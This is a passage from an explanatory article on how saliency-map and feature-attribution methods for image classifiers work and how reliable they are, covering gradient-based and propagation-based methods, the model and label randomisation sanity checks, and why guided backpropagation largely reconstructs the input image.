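# How reliable are saliency maps? Failures under randomisation, adversarial changes, preprocessing and noise

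## What is a saliency map, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The input is usually a photograph or medical scan, and the model is usually a neural network that sorts such images into classes. If the network classifies a photograph as "dog", the map gives each pixel a score, drawn as a heatmap that is brighter where the pixels mattered more to that answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. Any method that scores every input feature by its importance to one prediction is a *feature attribution*. The features can also be words or atoms; a saliency map shows the scores as an image when the features are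 pixels.

People want these maps because a network's output comes without reasons. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, imagine ten AI doctors who all diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. They suggest that most patients would first want to see the cancer pointed out in the scan. A network may also be right for the wrong reasons. It may rely on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task, such as the highway behind a car or the snow behind a wolf. A saliency map might expose this reliance when accuracy on similar data does not.

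Developers use maps for debugging too. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) examined a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although their neighbours differed. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design. They also made maps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and hoped that retina specialists would use them to decide borderline cases.

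### The parts of a network that matter here

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a standard network as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

Here x is the input, a list of pixel values. Each W is a table of *weights* and each b is a list of *biases*, and training adjusts both. A *layer* multiplies its input by weights, adds biases and applies φ. φ is usually the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most image networks are *convolutional*, which means their layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter's responses form a grid, called a feature map, that records where the filter's pattern occurs.

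The last layer produces one number per class, the *logit*, written S_c(x) for class c. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Attribution methods usually work on the logit because the probability of "dog" can rise only because the logit of "cat" falls, which would mix evidence about "cat" into an explanation of "dog".

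Almost everything below builds on the *gradient with respect to the input*, ∂S_c/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the logit changes as pixel i changes by a tiny amount, with the weights held fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes this rate for all pixels in a single pass from the output back to the input. Each ReLU lets the signal back through only if its input was positive in the forward pass.

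### Gradients and what they miss

The oldest of these maps is the size of the **gradient** itself,

Mᵢ = |∂S_c/∂xᵢ|

and its purpose is to find the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. For colour images Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value over the three colour channels. Their justification starts from a linear model, S_c = w·x + b, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear model approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that model.

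**Gradient times input** multiplies the two,

xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

to estimate how much a feature contributed, where the gradient alone gives only how sensitive the output is to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher, 10 against 1.05. But suppose the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. Then the first contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000, and gradient times input ranks them the other way round. Neither ranking is a mistake.

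Both methods fail when the output has levelled off, a condition called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

**Integrated gradients**, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight path from a *baseline* x′ to the input:

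(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is a reference input that represents "no information". For images it is usually a black image, and the choice of baseline affects the map. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. Integrated gradients always satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. In practice the integral is approximated by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were enough to come within 5% of the integral.

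Gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same to a person. **SmoothGrad** averages a map E over N copies of the input with random noise g added,

(1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ), with gₙ drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ²

to make the speckle fade. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. If one averages absolute values, as people often do, the result is not the gradient of any such smoothed network.

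### Methods that change the backward pass

Another family, *modified backpropagation methods*, also uses a single backward pass, but sends relevance back through the network by rules other than the true gradient.

**DeconvNet** came from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit inside the network. Their procedure runs the layers in reverse. It puts each value back at the position it came from wherever the network had kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood (max pooling), sets negative values to zero, and applies the filters flipped. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the ordinary gradient except at the ReLUs. **Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, is a variant meant to give clean pictures for a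 broader range of networks, including their own, which had no max pooling. If z is the input a ReLU had on the forward pass and R the signal that arrives on the way back, the ReLU sends on:

- gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if both z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

| Forward input z | Backward signal R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
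|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the negative signal means that the unit counted against the class, and both modified methods discard it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that such maps can miss the inputs that lowered the score. Both methods also return 0 in the example above, so they do not solve saturation.

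**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** treats the logit as a quantity to share out. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ)] Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

LRP aims to account for the whole score, and it conserves relevance from layer to layer except for what the biases absorb. The common ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks. LRP differs from that method only when it uses other rules, such as the γ-rule, which boosts positive contributions.

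**Deep Taylor Decomposition** derives its rules from a Taylor expansion at each layer and aims at sparser maps. In its usual form for ReLU layers it keeps only the positive weights, w⁺:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖw⁺ₖⱼ] Rⱼ

Ancona and colleagues observe that the method assumes the input holds no evidence against the class, so every score is positive or zero.

**DeepLIFT** brings in a baseline, with the purpose of getting past saturation in a single backward pass. At each ReLU or similar function φ it replaces the local slope with the average slope between baseline and input,

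g = (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′)

and multiplies the resulting "gradient" by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the saturation example the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output from 1 to 0. The average slope is 1/2, the distance is 2, and DeepLIFT gives 1, the same answer as integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found the two methods close in most of their tests. They come apart in networks whose units multiply one another, where DeepLIFT loses completeness.

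### Grad-CAM, and methods that only query the model

**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, to find the region that supports one class. It weights each feature map A_k by the average, over all positions, of the gradient of the logit with respect to that map, and adds them up:

ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ), with ωₖ = average of ∂S_c/∂Aₖ

That layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the map is blurry when enlarged to the image's size. **Guided Grad-CAM** recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. As a result, it ignores negative evidence, as guided backpropagation does.

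Other methods change only the input and measure how the output changes, without using the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell at each position. This method is easy to interpret but slow, and Ancona and colleagues show that the map depends on the size of the square. Two later methods of this kind are very widely used. **LIME** fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input and takes the importance scores from that model. **SHAP** estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all orders in which the features could be added.

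### Measuring how alike two maps are

Most reliability experiments compare two saliency maps of the same image, from before and after some change, using a numerical similarity score. The score can depend heavily on the similarity measure used.

Spearman's *rank correlation* compares only the order in which two maps rank the features. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for unrelated orders. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) computes it both with signed scores and with absolute values, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose one map gives three pixels the scores 3, −2 and 1, and another gives them −3, 2 and −1. With absolute values the maps are identical and the correlation is 1. With signed scores it is −1, because each pixel that counts for the class in one map counts against it in the other. Rank correlation also gives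 each of the thousands of unimportant pixels the same weight as each of the few important ones.

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch. For patches a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab it is

[(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

averaged over the image, where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM responds to shared local structure, so two maps that both trace the outline of a bird can score high even if they differ on which parts of the outline matter most.

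*Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. It covers the features a viewer would notice and leaves out the rest. Chance agreement is low when k is small. For example, two random maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image share on average about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

### Why there is no correct map to compare with

The goal is to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. For a trained network, there is usually no independent record of this, so the simpler method of comparing each map with the right answer is usually unavailable.

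Wang and colleagues note that assigning scores to features is an underdetermined problem, because there is one prediction and as many unknown scores as features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknown scores, and completeness adds only one equation. Even sensible methods with the same baseline can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it equally. Both attributions add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. Methods also disagree beyond toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

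Saliency maps can also be compared with human annotations, but these record where a person would look, which may differ from what the network uses. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had a 46.4% error rate, which was respectable for a network trained without location labels (the winner, trained for the task, had 29.9%). However, if a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map should highlight the snow and would therefore score poorly against a box around the wolf.

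A third option is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the model's score drops. But an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the altered images.

Some researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have. One axiom is completeness. Another is *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy implementation invariance, but DeepLIFT and LRP do not. Axioms are more useful for ruling methods out than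 for showing that they work. Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy the accepted axioms and still produce nothing useful.

Attractive maps can mislead, so researchers choose a property that a faithful map must have and test for it experimentally. A map of what a network has learned about dogs should change if that learning is erased, and it should stay the same under changes that affect neither the prediction nor how the network reaches it.

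## Do the maps change when the trained network is replaced by a random one?

Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights and biases, so replacing them with random numbers erases what it learned but leaves its architecture (the layers, filter sizes and connections) unchanged. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this to test saliency methods. They compared the map for a trained network with the map for a random network of the same architecture, using the same image. If the two maps are alike, the method produced them without using the learned weights, so the maps can't help someone find out what is wrong with those weights.

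The map should change when random weights replace the trained ones, as it does for a linear model. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so replacing trained weights of 3 and −1 with random values of 0.2 and 0.7 changes the map from (3, −1) to (0.2, 0.7).

Every attribution method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. An invariance rules a method out only for tasks in which the map has to respond to that change. For example, a map used to debug a network must depend on the weights, and a map used to explain how scans relate to diagnoses must depend on the labels. If the second map stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it would explain nothing about that relation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether maps depend on the weights with a *model randomisation test*, and whether they depend on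 the labels with a *label randomisation test*.

Random networks are also a useful control for interpretability methods other than saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar whether the language model was trained or random.

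### A first version with a stronger claim

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight test in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used 200 photographs from ten varied ImageNet classes and Inception v3, an image classifier that was right on 97% of images from these classes. They randomised the classifier step by step and computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change. Those from plain gradients and integrated gradients changed at first, but then stayed surprisingly consistent while the middle of the network was being randomised. The team drew the broad conclusion that random networks produce maps that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones.

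The workshop paper's criticism of saliency methods in general was too broad. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out that the workshop paper's comparison had dropped the signs of the scores. They repeated the test with a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they randomised the network, the rank correlation of integrated gradients stayed near 1.0 with absolute values but fell to 0.0 with signs. The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reports both versions and no longer criticises saliency methods in general, but names the methods that fail.

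### How the weight test works

Adebayo and colleagues used one large network and two kinds of small ones. The large one was again Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Its top five predictions included the right answer 93.9% of the time. The small ones classified MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% test accuracy. The other was a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers, and reached 98.7%.

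They randomised each network in two ways. In *cascading randomisation* they replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, working down from the layer that computes the logits. Layers already replaced stayed random, so by the end the whole network was random. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, one for each block of layers, and each step also replaced the biases and the variables of batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network). They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

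A cascade cannot isolate the effect of a lower layer, because all the higher layers are already random when it reaches that layer. *Independent randomisation* instead replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps every other layer as trained. If a map stays the same when only the top layer is random but changes when only the bottom layer is, it depends mostly on the bottom layer.

They then compared maps with four measures: rank correlation of the signed values, rank correlation of the absolute values, SSIM, and correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges in two images. To find how unrelated images score, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. For gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, every measure was within 0.005 of zero. So a score well above zero after randomisation means the two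 maps share structure, though that structure could come from the image or from the architecture.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM change

The gradient map changed visibly when the network's weights were randomised, as it should. On Inception v3, its rank correlation with the original map, computed with the signs of the values kept, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Grad-CAM maps also changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count the method among those that pass. But on Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, alongside those of the guided methods that fail. This is probably because a Grad-CAM map, enlarged to the size of the image, is smooth and often zero over large areas. SSIM is high where both maps are flat and close to zero, even if their bright regions lie in different places. Grad-CAM's pass is therefore based on the visible change in its maps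 and on the other measures.

### Guided backpropagation hardly changes

Guided backpropagation's maps of the trained Inception v3 look like crisp drawings of the object. The paper reports no change in the method's maps at any stage of the cascade, on any network or dataset. Randomising a single layer independently also left the maps almost unchanged, whichever layer it was.

"No change" was an overstatement. In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that guided backpropagation does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but that randomising the lower layers does distort the map. Even the map of a fully random network still closely resembles the input image, however, and they left their conclusions unchanged. The correction does little to make the method more useful for debugging. The higher layers combine simple patterns into evidence for a class, so a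 map that does not depend on their weights can hardly show why the network classified an image as "junco" rather than some other bird.

The problem also occurs with medical images. Adebayo and colleagues trained Inception v4, a relative of the same network, to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, using data from a Radiological Society of North America challenge. They made one guided backpropagation map with the trained network and one with completely random weights, and the two were virtually indistinguishable. This is a single example, but *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) repeats the cascade on chest X-rays and also reports that guided backpropagation yields a very similar map even after a significant fraction of the network has been reset.

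The evidence on Guided Grad-CAM is weaker. Its maps are products of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so they should normally change when the Grad-CAM maps do, but the reported maps did not. A peer reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures next to them. They were non-zero even in a corner where the Grad-CAM weight was zero, which is impossible for a product. The reviewer suspected an implementation error. This does not affect the case against guided backpropagation, but the result for Guided Grad-CAM needs independent confirmation.

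### Integrated gradients look the same and rank differently

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the maps remained similar to the originals by rank correlation with absolute values, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately, following the same curve as for the plain gradient.

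Both observations are correct, because taking absolute values hides changes of sign. The bird's wing stays bright even if its pixels switch from counting for the class to counting against it. The weights do influence these maps, but mainly through the signs, which the usual heatmap does not show.

The maps still largely show the image itself, because both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from the baseline). Adebayo and colleagues tested this effect without a network. They multiplied an image x separately by two unrelated random vectors, u and v, and found that the two products were still similar. Multiplying a noisy gradient by the input may therefore reproduce mostly the input.

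*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the multiplication directly by running the cascade on an Inception network, using integrated gradients with and without the usual final multiplication by x − x′. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and SSIM was almost half as high as with it. Rank correlation was close to zero in both versions once the last layer was randomised.

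Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tried BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative film reviews. Its maps became dissimilar after randomisation whether or not they were multiplied by the input. Such a model receives words as lists of numbers with no visible shape, and adding up the scores over each list cancels most of what the input contributes. The input's outline therefore persists mainly in maps of images. For these, Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise making maps both with and without the multiplication to see how much of the picture comes from it.

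### Newer networks and more methods

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a rerun of the weight test, with values for many methods. It covers two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. The test set had 565 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average rank correlation, with absolute values, between the maps of the trained network and those of its randomised copy. Dashes mark methods not applied to the transformer.

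| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.224 | – |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LIME | 0.257 | constant map | 0.248 |
| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 |

The methods rank in mostly the same order as in the 2018 results. Gradients and Grad-CAM are closest to zero, and the methods that multiply by the input score higher. But the values for integrated gradients, between 0.2 and 0.3, are far below the correlation of nearly 1.0 on MNIST. The MNIST correlation is higher partly because about 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero in both maps. Ordinary photographs have few such pixels.

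The rerun randomised the network slightly less than the original did, leaving the normalisation layers and parts of the transformer as trained. This may explain some of what remained in the maps. The rerun also omitted guided backpropagation, so it provides no evidence for or against the main finding of 2018.

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients, but image structure can still enter their maps through *superpixels*, the patches of similar neighbouring pixels that both methods scored in this experiment. An algorithm cuts these patches out of the image before either method queries the network. On VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, the HOG correlation between maps from the trained and random networks was about 0.86 for both methods, although their rank correlations were low. The patch borders are the same in both maps, so a viewer would see the same outlines filled with different amounts of colour. On ResNet-50,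 the random network's output did not depend on the patches, so the maps were constant.

### Training on shuffled labels

In the label randomisation test, the network is trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that one picture of a 0 might be labelled 7 and another 3. They then trained the small networks until these gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising, since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then made maps of the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the correct labels.

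Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps changed too, and broke up into more disconnected pieces.

The guided backpropagation maps did change visibly this time, but they remained plausible. For a handwritten 0, the map for the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores across most of the digit. Someone who saw only this map could mistake it for evidence that the network had recognised the digit by its shape.

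The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, as in the weight test, and the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought it conceivable that an analyst would accept such maps as legitimate. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly concludes from the two tests together that only two of the methods fully passed, and that some of the others produced maps that differed numerically between the two networks but not visibly.

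This test is harder to interpret than the other because a network that has memorised thousands of digits, unlike a random network, has learned a good deal about digits. The strokes that help it tell training images apart may be the same ones that help an ordinary network classify them. One of the peer reviewers raised this point, while agreeing that one would hope to see a difference. Some overlap between the maps may therefore be legitimate. The test also covers only small networks and simple images, and has no equivalent on ImageNet.

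### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so its output does not explain a network's prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps of Inception v3 for photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier. Some of the maps closely resembled the edge detector's output. By SSIM, the most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which had barely responded to randomisation.

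They also set every non-edge pixel in an image to zero and made saliency maps of the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like those of the full image, which suggests that the two methods rely mostly on edges.

Why would a network with random weights yield edges at all? Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for the simplest convolutional network, which slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

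∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. So the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an evenly lit region they are all in the same state, and every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs differs, and so does the score.

A single row of pixels shows how an untrained filter can make an edge stand out. In a row with brightnesses 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, a filter that adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour gives 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 at the fourth pixel. The ReLU is therefore off there and on everywhere else. Away from the two ends of the row, each pixel then has a gradient of 1, except for the third, fourth and fifth pixels, around the edge, which have 0, 0 and 2. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something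 similar may happen in deep networks, but they proved it only for this one layer.

A map that looks like the output of an edge detector may still be correct. Convolutional networks detect edges in their first layers, and a trained network may well use a bird's outline to help recognise the bird. Another reviewer of the paper observed that a one-layer convolutional network is an edge detector followed by a sum, so a map full of edges could be the right answer. The case against guided backpropagation comes from the randomisation test, in which its maps still show the outlines after the learned weights are replaced with random ones.

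The comparison is better evidence about how people judge the maps. An object's edges lie where the object is, so a map of edges will nearly always highlight what a viewer expects the network to use. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. A developer who picks the method with the sharpest and most sensible maps may choose one that would produce the same maps for an untrained network.

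### What a pass or a failure means

Failing the weight test is stronger evidence than passing it. A map that does not depend on the weights cannot be faithful to what they compute, but a map can depend on the weights and still be useless. For example, a method that seeded a random-number generator with the sum of a network's weights would produce a completely different pattern of noise for every network. It would pass the test with a correlation of zero and explain nothing. *Playing the network backward* gives the same warning about gradients, whose near-zero scores show that they respond to the weights but not that they are faithful.

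Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as checks to run before using a method, and described the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They also noted that scaling every map to the same range, as they did before comparing them, hides some of the information a method provides, such as the completeness of integrated gradients. They had no accepted measure of how similar two maps look to a person, so they used several.

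A failure also applies only to the networks and images tested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments in which guided backpropagation passes on a different task. Moreover, the architecture of a random network still shapes how it processes an image. The workshop paper cites a convolutional network with random weights whose features let a simple classifier, the only part that was trained, classify MNIST digits with an error of 2%. A map that does not depend on the weights may therefore still contain information about the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues accept such maps for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

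## Why do some methods ignore the network they are meant to explain?

When a map stays the same after randomisation, its pattern most likely comes from the image itself. Researchers have found three ways this happens. Guided backpropagation sums many filters in a way that reconstructs the image. Rules that pass back only positive relevance lose the contribution of the last layers. Methods that multiply by the input put the input's outline on the map regardless of what the network computes.

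### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a very small random network. It has three layers: the image, a convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a layer that computes the logits. The convolutional layer compares each of its N filters wᵢ with every small patch yⱼ of the image, so the logit of class c is

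S_c = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ max(0, wᵢ·yⱼ)

where vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class c. Every weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

In the backward pass, a method adds vᵢⱼwᵢ to the map at the position of patch j for each filter i that it lets through. By the ReLU rules given earlier, the gradient lets a filter through if wᵢ·yⱼ > 0, DeconvNet if vᵢⱼ > 0, and guided backpropagation only if both are positive.

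In a small example, a two-pixel patch, y = (1, 0), passes through four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with v = 1 and once with v = −1. Only the first two filters respond positively to the patch. The gradient adds each of these two once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0). DeconvNet adds all four filters with v = 1, which also cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation adds only the two responding filters with v = 1, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness.

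Four filters are too few to copy every patch. The patch (3, 1), for example, would also come back as (2, 0). With many random filters the copy becomes accurate, because the sum approaches N times its average. The average of max(0, v) is s/√(2π), and the average of the filters that respond to y, counting the others as zero, is

(s/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The filters' components perpendicular to the patch y cancel, since they are as often positive as negative. Only filters with a positive component along y remain, so their average points in the direction of y. Guided backpropagation therefore puts a copy of each patch back in its place, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The gradient and DeconvNet produce noise because the gradient has the average of v as a factor, DeconvNet has the average of w, and both averages are zero.

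The guided backpropagation map does not depend on the chosen class, because the weights v affect it only through their average, which is the same for every class. The copies of the image patches all have the same length, so a dim patch appears as strongly as a bright one. Nie and colleagues therefore idealise the original patches as equal in length to prove that the map recovers the image exactly.

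If p is the number of values in one filter, about p/ε² filters keep the error of the average below ε with high probability, up to factors that the estimate leaves out. A 3 by 3 filter on three colour channels has p = 27, so an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. In practice, fewer were enough for a recognisable picture, and 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels returned a clear image of a tabby cat.

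Small filters are essential to this. In a fully connected network every hidden unit takes in the whole image, so p is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation gave only noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, but the result was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

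### Why DeconvNet does the same, and what training changes

DeconvNet produces noise in this small network, but in real networks its maps resemble the image. The difference comes from max pooling. In the backward pass, max pooling returns the signal only to the position of the largest response in each neighbourhood, and that response is usually positive. The signal therefore mostly passes through filters that responded to the patch. Guided backpropagation requires this but DeconvNet's own rule does not, so max pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation.

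The match is imperfect because a neighbourhood may contain no positive response, and positive responses that are not the largest get no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd texture in DeconvNet maps. When they added a pooling layer to the random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient stayed noisy.

Depth makes little difference as long as the weights are random. The signal propagated back to the first layer is still approximately a set of independent random numbers with mean zero, so the same averaging applies. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

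Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. The trained weights do affect which parts of the image remain, so randomising the lower layers distorts a guided backpropagation map.

The last layers have much less effect. Nie and colleagues compared the incoming weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their distributions were almost the same. They infer that all neurons in this layer send back nearly the same picture, so how a class weights them hardly matters. This inference is weaker than the theorem, because two neurons are a small sample and two sets of weights can have the same distribution without being equal.

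Their experiments support the conclusion better. When the network had trained weights up to the last block of convolutional layers and random weights above that, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as it did for the fully trained network. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

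### Positive-only rules lose the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in Deep Taylor Decomposition and in the LRP rule called α1β0, which is equivalent to it in layers that follow a ReLU. Both share out relevance by positive contributions only. For a given image, these shares form a matrix Z at each layer, and none of its entries is negative. The map is then the product

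R = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙr

where Z₁ belongs to the layer next to the image and r is the relevance at the output, which specifies the class to explain.

Multiplying non-negative matrices makes their columns more alike. Each column of a product AB is a mixture of the columns of A, and with no negative amounts in the mixture it has to lie between them. Every further matrix narrows the range of possible directions. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) illustrates how fast this can happen:

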